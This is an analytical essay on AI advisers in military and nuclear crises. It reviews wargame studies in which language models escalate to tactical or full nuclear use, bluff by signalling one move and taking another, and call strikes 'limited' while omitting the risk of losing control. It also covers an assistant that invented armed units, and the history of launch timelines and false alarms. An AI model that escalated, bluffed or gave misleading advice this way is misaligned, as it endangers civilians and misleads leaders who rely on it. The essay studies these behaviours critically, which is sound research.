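Good options may still fail to help the person who receives them. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, using an assistant they had built. Most of the researchers worked for CAE, which makes the simulation they used, and one worked for the British defence ministry's research laboratory. In the simulation, ten CAE employees without military experience protected a secure site from intruders, attacks and other hazards. Each had a drone, a patrol boat,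 a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

The assistant used three of OpenAI's models. The first read the mission's goals, the rules, the list of threats and some US Army training manuals, and spent about two minutes writing a plan for the whole scenario. The second used that plan to suggest a next step within about ten seconds of each change in the situation. The third answered questions. Participants could question a suggestion, such as sending the guard to the gate, but they never directly saw the overall plan behind it.

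Each participant did four runs, two with the assistant and two without. In the easier runs, five threats appeared one after another. In the harder runs, fourteen appeared, sometimes at the same time. In the harder runs, participants investigated about 84 percent of the threats without the assistant and 67 percent with it, a drop from roughly twelve threats to nine. They fully resolved nearly the same share of threats, 42 percent without the assistant and 41 percent with it.

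Eye tracking suggests that this happened because people spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which reduced the time they spent watching the simulation by about a quarter. Its advice came as dense text that they had to read in full. They also asked it roughly one complex question per run, so most of their attention to it went on monitoring its output.

The researchers judged most of the suggestions credible, although they didn't formally measure accuracy. Some answers were wrong. When a participant asked whether more armed units were available, the assistant said there were, but its instructions listed only one. It also put the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. Price and colleagues recommend that future systems check outputs against the scenario's rules, military doctrine and physical limits. Their own system had no such check, which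 could have caught the invented armed units.

A study of ten novices doing a simple task can't establish how well AI would help experienced officers, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but people would still have to read what it wrote. Still, the study measures how well people did their job once they had the options, which the 97 percent figure does not.

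### From tactics to strategy

The DASH judges could check whether a plan would work with the fuel and forces available. But a president considering a nuclear reply needs to know whether it would make the attacker stop, and that depends on people whose thinking she can only guess at. A plan can pass every check on range and timing and still start a larger war. No agreed test of viability exists for such a choice, partly because nobody can rerun a crisis with a different decision.

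The closest evidence comes from business strategy, where researchers have asked experienced people to rate AI-written plans and tested whether AI helps people predict which ventures will succeed.

Csaszar and colleagues took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. To keep the comparison fair, they had a model correct the entrepreneurs' grammar and spelling. Then 250 people with investment experience rated the plans without knowing which ones GPT-3.5 had completed.

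The AI's versions scored slightly higher (0.14 standard deviations). Evaluators recommended accepting the entrepreneurs' plans 57 percent of the time and the AI's versions about 62 percent of the time. Nearly all of the gain came from plans that the accelerator had rejected, and the AI's versions of accepted plans did no better than the originals. If this pattern held for military staffs, AI would improve weak options more than strong ones.

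In this experiment, though, people had already done much of the strategic work. The entrepreneurs had decided which problem was worth solving, and the AI proposed how to solve it, as a military system does when it receives the commander's intent. The ratings were also opinions about what would succeed. They were somewhat informative, since evaluators favoured the plans that the accelerator had independently accepted, but persuasive writing can raise a rating without improving the plan.

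The researchers then had a language model score 138 plans from a start-up competition and compared its scores with those of the investors who had judged it. The correlation was 0.52, so the model's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the investors' scores. Agreement was strongest on finances, at 0.57, and weakest on innovation, at 0.21. Inconsistency among the investors may explain part of the disagreement on innovation. The low agreement is still a reason for caution about letting a model cut hundreds of options down to five, because its judgement of unusual plans is the least likely to match that of experienced people.

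*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* tested how accurately 348 participants could predict which of two start-ups would be more successful. Some had a time limit, and some could use a language model. Neither the time limit nor the model significantly changed their accuracy. Those who used the model reported more information overload and less ownership of the analysis. The study could have missed a small effect, and it gave people two options instead of asking an AI to write new ones. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a leader short of time will choose better simply because an AI is available.

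### How much the options differ

A leader with three hundred options may have very little choice if they are all variations on one action. In Henley's account, Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. If there were six routes, five ways to arrange the refuelling and ten departure times, the commander would have 300 courses of action, about as many as the two companies in DASH 2 produced per problem. Because all 300 are bombing raids, they are useful to a commander who has already decided to bomb but don't help her decide whether to bomb, wait or negotiate.

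The official DASH accounts report the number of options but not how different they are. A better measure would group plans by purpose and by what they would commit the country to, then count the groups. By that measure, the 300 raids are one option, and adding a plan to wait would make two.

Research on writing provides indirect evidence that language models make people's work more alike. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which writers who used AI produced stories that were more creative and enjoyable but also more similar to one another. When several staffs share a model, it is hard for any one of them to notice that its options resemble the others', and an adversary with access to a similar model might be able to guess those options.

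The similarity is avoidable. The same paper cites Padmakumar and He, who found that how alike people's texts become depends on how alike the model's suggestions are, and Boussioux and colleagues, who argue that users can get more varied output through their instructions. A staff officer could tell a model to give each option a different purpose and to include one that uses no force and one that delays the decision. The officer has to ask for this before the software ranks the options, because a ranking by speed or damage to the target would put the option to delay at the bottom.

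## What AI models recommend in simulated crises

A staff officer can ask a model to include in its list an option that delays or uses no force, but the model may still recommend a different one. Researchers have tried to find out what models recommend by placing them in simulated crises and recording their choices.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. In the first, Rivera and colleagues had models play wargames among invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. The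 later studies below have no human comparison group.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, ran the most detailed test of how deadlines affect models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

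On each turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move (the signal) and chose its actual move (the action), which could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither received the other's signal until the following turn.

The models picked actions from a list of 30, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number to measure escalation, but the models saw only the names and descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a first strike with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and full strategic nuclear war 1,000. Payne chose the spacing between these numbers, so averages are only a rough guide.

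After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game outright. To simulate accidents, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing any nuclear-level action, including a signal, with one up to three steps higher. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

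### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models were told about, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak action was 175 without a deadline, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Its win rate rose from 0 percent without a deadline to 75 percent with one. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

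| | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The other two models hardly changed their average action under a deadline, so the games don't show that deadlines generally make models escalate. Claude was already escalating a great deal without a deadline. It won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 but lost all three with a deadline, mainly because GPT-5.2 had stopped holding back.

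In one game, the two were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover and that, although nuclear use was extremely dangerous, "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a worse fallback made a more extreme plan acceptable.

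A deadline in these games was a final turn and did not shorten the time a model had to think. Payne's results therefore show what models do when waiting will soon mean defeat, but not whether they reason worse when rushed. In a real crisis, a closing decision window would create the same threat of defeat and also leave people less time to check the model's advice.

The models' opponents had trouble anticipating the shift from restraint to escalation. In a 20-turn game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would order an all-out conventional mobilisation, but it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. A staff that had seen GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises could make the same mistake when using it as an adviser.

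It is hard to say how much of this was due to the deadlines, because Payne built them into particular scenarios instead of assigning them separately. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while the wording of two of the four deadline scenarios came close to a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. Payne told the models in the first-strike scenario that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the regime-survival scenario that all options must be considered. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even in the first-strike scenario. This would be the best evidence that the deadlines had an effect, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

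The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, this would happen about 3 percent of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the wording of the scenarios is still plausible as one. All three companies have since replaced these models.

### What the 95 percent figure means

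Payne's study became known for its 95 percent figure, which news reports have used to mean several things. Verkkouutiset's Finnish news report *Tekoälymallit eskaloivat kriisien simulaatiot ydinsodiksi* said that the models escalated crises to nuclear war in about 95 percent of scenarios. That is wrong if it means a full nuclear exchange, because a side reached strategic nuclear war only three times in the 21 games.

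GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and tactical strikes on turn 19 in the other, and the program escalated both choices. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* applies the figure to signals and threats. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, but he also writes that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. His own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), says they were used in almost all games. Correcting the headlines to "signalling, not use" would therefore understate his findings.

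The figure for use may still be somewhat high. Payne appears to count every action that scored 450 or more as tactical use, but that range includes the threat to destroy cities and the final warning. A side that made one of these threats without firing a nuclear weapon would therefore count as having used one. By this measure, Claude used nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

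The program's accident rule came into play in 86 percent of the games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reports this figure as the rate of unintended escalation and mistakenly takes it to mean that the models went beyond their own reasoning.

### Why no model gave ground

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. A losing model might fight less hard, but no model chose any of these concessions during the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

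Payne suggests that training may have made concession harder for the models to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game's rules discouraged concession. The side that took the stronger action gained territory, so a model that conceded while its opponent kept pushing would lose some, and the scoring did not reward ending the crisis peacefully.

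The scenarios also described backing down as disastrous. In one, it would set off a wave of defections among allies, and in another it would mean a great power's terminal decline. This wording may have pushed the models towards more extreme actions.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed some of these conditions. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, let the players describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and gave them no goals. The players staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

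League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives and not from the models' dispositions. They contrast this with an argument by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that covers deterrence theory and coercion much more than calming a crisis. Both explanations could be true, since an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on that literature. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit they can't tell whether the lack of goals or the free-form moves made their first games calmer than Payne's.

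If they are right about objectives, the wording of the commander's intent matters a great deal. "Settle the dispute on our terms" and "keep the dispute from becoming a war" could both honestly describe what a leader wants, but a model might draft very different options from each.

### The same models with different questions

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for recommendations instead of having them play a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, the company leading Thunderforge. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five actions to a named country: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked each model every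 question five times and shuffled the options each time.

Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Nuclear recommendations rose significantly in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. GPT-5.2's increase was 4 points, much smaller than its change in Payne's deadline games, so alarming words alone may not explain its behavior in those games. The comparison is loose, however, because these were single questions without a score or an opponent.

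Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked a different question and got nearly the opposite result. Nine models advised a country in the last round of a fictional contest for resources. Only that country had nuclear weapons, so launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The instructions said the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. In the version where the country was about to win anyway, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

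All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, crossed the tactical threshold in 64 percent of its games in Payne's, and launched almost every time in Touchent's. The goal, the scoring and the available actions shaped what it recommended, so no single rate of escalation describes the model. In a real staff, somebody has to write at least the goal and the request.

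Touchent also found that telling a model which language to reason in could change its advice. Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37 percent when given the same English prompt and told to reason in Japanese. Several other models, including GPT-5.2, launched nearly every time in every language. In the ordinary English runs, Claude Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 cases where its reasoning contained moral terms such as "civilians", compared with 11 of the other 17. This suggests checking whether a model's rationale for a strike mentions the people it would kill, although it doesn't prove that the moral language caused the restraint.

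### Advisers and leaders

One could object that Payne's models played national leaders, whereas a staff model answers a leader's question. An adviser can set out several options, and the leader can reject them all. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, describing one as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so a model playing that leader may have been acting as the description required.

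This is a good reason not to treat Payne's rates as forecasts of what a military assistant would recommend. But making a model an adviser doesn't ensure restraint. The models in the other two studies were acting as advisers, and those in one study recommended nuclear strikes far more often than those in the other.

An adviser's recommendations also matter more when the leader has little time to question them. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are extremely compressed. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision makers with information. This could happen even if each recommendation were sensible. None of the three studies included a human leader who received the model's output,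 so they can't show how often a leader would order what a model recommends.

### How a model's preferences reach the menu

A model can shape a leader's choice by leaving an option out. Jensen and colleagues tested how omissions affect the models themselves by rerunning a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control, where the original choices were to cooperate or not. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original arms control choices left out the recommendation that the models made most often when they could, so a leader given only those two would not have known that a conditional deal was worth considering.

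The models in Payne's study never chose concessions, which raises the opposite concern that a model drafting its own list might leave them out. The study doesn't test this, since concessions were always on the list. A staff could check by asking a model for options without mentioning concessions and counting how often it proposes one.

Ranking an option first is a less obvious way to influence a leader, and the model may rank the options differently each time. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If a model had a 20 percent chance of ranking a nuclear threat first in any one run, a staff that ran the question five times would have a 67 percent chance of seeing that ranking at least once. If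 the results differed, the staff would know that the top recommendation was partly a matter of chance, which a leader could not tell from a single list.

When a model screens a list of options, their order can also affect its choice. The effect was small on escalation, but on arms control Llama chose whichever option came second 65 percent of the time, although the order was random.

The description of an option can also mislead. GPT-5.2 called its nuclear strikes on turn 19 "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into full nuclear war on the same turn. GPT-5.2 may have described the plan accurately, but it left out the chance of losing control. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, five such actions have a 41 percent chance of causing at least one. Payne chose those odds for his game, and nobody knows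 the real ones. Still, a leader offered a "limited" strike needs some estimate of how likely it is to stay limited.

These studies suggest that congruence, the α in Aghion and Tirole's model, isn't a fixed property of an AI adviser. They don't measure it, because they don't compare an AI model's choices with what a particular leader wanted. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers on escalation, so replacing one model with another could change how well the advice suits the same leader. Answers also varied with the country being advised. Models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

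Inconsistency also limits congruence. If a leader would always prefer the same action in a given situation, a model that gives its usual recommendation in four runs out of five can agree with her at most 80 percent of the time, and it will agree less often if that recommendation isn't the action she prefers.

The most troubling possibility for a leader short of time is that α falls as the deadline approaches. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of cases, but in the deadline games it did so every time. A president who wanted above all to avoid nuclear use might have found the model an excellent adviser in the open-ended games. If she had formed her opinion of it there, she would check its advice least under a deadline, when it had moved furthest from what she wanted.

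## How much time a nuclear decision allows and how it can be lengthened

A leader is likely to check advice least when a deadline is close, so it matters how much time there is. For a launch under attack, the missiles' flight time sets the limit. A missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Other people need some of those minutes to detect the attack, decide whether it is real, send the order and fire, so the president has only the remaining time to decide.

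### The timeline from detection to launch

Bruce Blair, a launch officer for silo-based missiles in the 1970s who later argued for abolishing nuclear weapons, published a detailed timeline of the nuclear decision process in *Loose cannons* (2020). The timeline assumes that Russia fires only land-based missiles.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
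| By 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | Staff notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | A Pentagon duty officer describes the attack and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and crews confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and proves her identity |
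| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon writes and sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Missile crews check the order and prepare to fire |
| 22 to 27 | The silo-based missiles leave in a staggered salvo |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

In this table, the president has about seven minutes to decide, although Blair's text gives roughly six. The Congressional Research Service estimates less than ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best. The estimates may differ partly because they assume deliberation starts at different times. In Blair's timeline, radar confirmation can come as late as minute 15. A president who waited for it before considering a reply would have two minutes, which is close to Lewis's estimate.

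The other steps are hard to shorten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives two minutes for launching silo-based missiles and twelve for launching those on submarines, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision. In Blair's timeline, the steps other than the president's deliberation take about 15 minutes before the first American missile launches. If an attack came from a submarine whose missiles would arrive in 15 minutes, the president would have no time to deliberate. Blair thinks such an attack would rule out launch on warning, his term for launch under attack.

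Most of the American arsenal does not need such a fast decision. Blair expects that even if the president decides by minute 17, American submarines will start firing only at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Bombers based in the United States take at least eight hours to attack. The deadline at minute 17 comes from the silo-based missiles and from the fear that the attack will kill the president or cut her off from the forces.

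### Two-sensor confirmation and conference calls

The rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack guards against errors that affect only one of them. Sunlight that looks like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite produces no radar echo. An object in space can look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning engine for the satellite to detect. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered such an object as a submarine-launched missile, and the alarm led to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive.

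These conferences are calls that link command posts, commanders and officials. As Chambers and colleagues explain, advisers will probably have held one before the president joins. The advisers can call a more senior conference or end the discussion if they find the warning is false, so many calls never involve the president.

In a launch under attack, the participants have about five minutes for these calls, from minute 4 to minute 9. Blair says advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

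### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The cause was a test scenario that had got into the live warning system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. According to *False Alarm*, a declassified memorandum to the president, the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The error therefore spread before anyone had checked it.

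Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

Other accounts give eight minutes. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that "attack was underway", which would mean that its staff had accepted the alarm. Blair writes that in the two most frightening episodes, crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm and lost their jobs because the rules allowed only three. His account fits better with the decision to stand the forces down, so the headline may be missing the word "no".

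On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the warning system display another Soviet attack. By the usual account, the chip put 2s in place of 0s in the missile count, so the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. These inconsistencies gave officers one reason to doubt the attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that they also checked the warning sensors, which showed nothing unusual. This was probably the other eight-minute alarm that Blair mentions, although he gives no dates.

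Almost identical data appeared three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that officers handled the warning without a Threat Assessment Conference, but some bomber crews started their engines. In a memo that Time quotes, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead them again. He was relying on people to catch such errors when he added that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

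The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Within a few minutes, before ground radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack, he reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but a different report from him would have given his superiors a much harder decision.

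On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the crews had not received the notice. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Tracking showed within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some suspect Yeltsin exaggerated it.

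In the two American cases, officers rejected the alarm by comparing the display with the sensors that were supposed to feed it. Petrov had no second sensor to consult in time, so he compared the warning with his idea of how a war would start. He happened to be right, but a small strike on Soviet command posts could have produced the same warning.

### Whether every false warning was caught in time

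Chambers and colleagues state that people correctly identified all past false missile warnings before they "rose to a presidential employment decision". The American cases support this if it means that no false warning forced a president to choose between launching and waiting. But that is a low standard, and the cases met it only narrowly.

In Blair's timeline, satellites detect a launch at minute 1, and the crews have three minutes to report. If they took eight minutes, as they did in the two worst cases, they would catch the error at minute 9, just as the duty officer was due to start briefing the president.

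In a well-known but doubtful story, the 1979 alarm came even closer to reaching President Carter. The former defence secretary Robert Gates tells it in his memoirs, which Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes. In his account, William Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom, who was his military assistant, called back to say that other warning systems showed no launches. According to *On June 3, 1980, warning*, a forum post about notes that Odom made at the time, Brzezinski may have confused two alarms, and the call may never have happened.

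The Norwegian rocket fits the claim least well because the warning reached a president, although he was Russian and there is no sign that he came close to ordering a launch. Blair adds that officials notified George W. Bush and Barack Obama in real time of ambiguous threats after foreign missiles flew in confusing patterns. Those missiles were real, so the warnings weren't false in the same sense, but the notifications show that uncertain warnings can reach an American president.

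A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If warning crews missed one in three serious false alarms, they would still catch five in a row about 13 percent of the time. Counting the smaller alarms that crews dismissed makes the record look better, but those were easier tests.

The more important problem is that nearly all these alarms came when nobody expected an attack that day, which helped people dismiss them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm convincing enough to pass the early checks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on a given day, and that a real attack would always trigger the alarm. If the chance of a real attack that day is one in a million, an alarm is about 99 percent likely to be false. If the two countries are already fighting and the chance is 1 in 100, the same alarm is about 99 percent likely to be real. The crews would be right to take it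 seriously, but if it were false, the fighting would encourage them to believe it anyway.

Chambers and colleagues count the use of context as a safeguard. Blair argues the opposite about a crisis, when leaders expect a strike and so tend to believe a warning. The calculation supports both views, because the safeguard works well in peacetime and poorly when war seems close.

### Acting wrongly and failing to act

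The 2019 study came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 experts, mostly current and former officials and officers, then held a workshop and two tabletop exercises. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective.

Chambers and colleagues describe two mistakes that a short decision window can lead to. A president might misunderstand the situation and order a strike that is unjustified, too large or useless. The extreme case is a massive launch in response to a false warning. They think it more likely that a president would misjudge a real war, for example by ordering a limited strike that kills many civilians and provokes a larger attack. The president might also fail to act in time. If an adversary were preparing more strikes and she hesitated because she didn't trust the assessment, she could lose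 the chance to prevent them.

A longer checking procedure would make a launch on a false warning less likely, but it would also make the decision-maker more likely to miss a real deadline. Any proposal to slow the process down therefore has to address both risks.

The study describes people moving back and forth between assessment and options, with a launch as only one possible result. This fits a regional war well. Chambers and colleagues think that in the most likely urgent case, an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon against an ally, and the president has hours or days to decide, with no exact deadline. Blair's timeline covers the least likely case, a massive attack on the United States. With seven minutes to decide, people would have to go almost straight from the warning to a choice.

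### Four ways to relieve the pressure

The most direct remedy is to gain more time. Better missile sensors would add little, because satellites already detect a launch within about a minute and nothing can lengthen the flight. Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. They see more promise in detecting preparations for a launch, for example by spotting unusual missile movements or intercepting orders. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routines of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to spot a change, but that ability has declined. A false sign of preparations would do limited harm, because it would prompt people to plan rather than fire.

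Another remedy is to use the available time better. Most senior advisers have little experience of nuclear decisions and could spend part of a crisis learning the procedure and its vocabulary. Chambers and colleagues propose annual exercises for them, a clearer visual display of the situation, and a handbook for each nuclear-armed adversary that covers its weapons, its strategy and the decisions likely to arise. They think preparing advisers and improving the process would bring the most benefit for the least cost. These measures would not lengthen Blair's timeline, but a president who had rehearsed would spend fewer of her seven minutes asking what the options meant.

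The third remedy is to reduce the need to decide quickly, mainly by making the missiles and the command system more likely to survive an attack. The United States could put land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which the Obama administration considered but rejected. It could also send more submarines to sea in a crisis, or build conventional weapons that can hit some of the same targets. Above all, Chambers and colleagues want a more resilient command system, because a president who expects to lose contact with the forces has a reason to act while she still can.

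During the Cold War, the United States had a riskier way of gaining time. According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorised senior officers in advance to launch if an attack had cut them off from the country's leaders (Kennedy left his predecessor's instructions in place). This eased the pressure to fire before the warheads landed, since the officers could still retaliate afterwards, but a president might lose control of the weapons in the confusion of a war. The Clinton administration ended the practice in the early 1990s.

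The last remedy is to give up the option of a prompt launch. A president could rule it out privately or publicly. Alternatively, engineers could change the missiles so that crews would need hours or days to make them ready, a step called de-alerting.

### The dispute over launch on warning

Chambers and colleagues reject this last remedy. They argue that Russia would be more tempted to attack if it could count on destroying American missiles in their silos, and that the possibility of a fast and unpredictable reply makes such an attack harder to plan. They also worry that both sides would rush to make their missiles ready again in a crisis, which might give one side a reason to strike before the other had finished. Crews who rarely practised a prompt launch might also make more mistakes. A private promise would not avoid these problems, because adversaries could find out about it. Chambers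 and colleagues are more open to an agreement that also binds Russia, but say that Russia has shown little interest.

Blair replies that the study treats a danger as an advantage. The risk that a rushed president might order an excessive strike could frighten Russia before a war, but once missiles were flying it could also get American cities destroyed. He describes an exercise in which, according to a general who stood beside Carter, the president angrily ordered a massive strike in response to a limited Soviet one. People who play the president in exercises still complain that the process "jams" them into deciding too early. Blair also quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that the system was built to push a president towards launching before the first warheads arrived.

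The option of launching on warning is nearly as old as the missiles. In 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner noted that detecting a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its own missiles before it lost them, according to the National Security Archive. The first warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice. Blair thinks launch on warning became feasible only in the early 1970s, when satellites could detect missiles soon after lift-off.

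Although their conclusions differ, both sides want a stronger command system and accept that fear of losing it pushes a president to act early. Blair believes that the present system would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. This is his most serious criticism of American policy, but it also weakens the case for immediately giving up prompt launch, because a president who waited might be unable to order any retaliation. His proposal therefore depends on building a command system that can survive a first strike, and it is more convincing as a plan for after that is done.

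Official policy takes a middle position. It keeps the option, but the Biden administration reaffirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Releases New Legal Analysis*, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn criticise procedures that favour speed over deliberation. They want changes to forces and policy that would give American and Russian leaders more than minutes to decide.

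In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD, suggests a compromise he calls "decide under attack". The president could order a retaliatory strike that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, airborne bombers and any surviving silo-based missiles. She could cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, but the strike would go ahead if the attack was real and killed her. She could still order an immediate launch if she was certain.

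This deals with both mistakes in the 2019 study. A president who doubts the warning no longer has to choose between an irreversible launch and possibly no reply. But after a delayed order, forces fire if they hear nothing further, whereas after an ordinary decision to wait they do not. Winnefeld accepts that a false warning could then cause a war if the command system failed or the president became incapacitated with no successor at hand, but he considers that combination extremely unlikely. His estimate assumes that the failures are independent, yet a cyberattack that caused the false warning might also damage the links needed to cancel the order.

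### Where AI could add time or take it away

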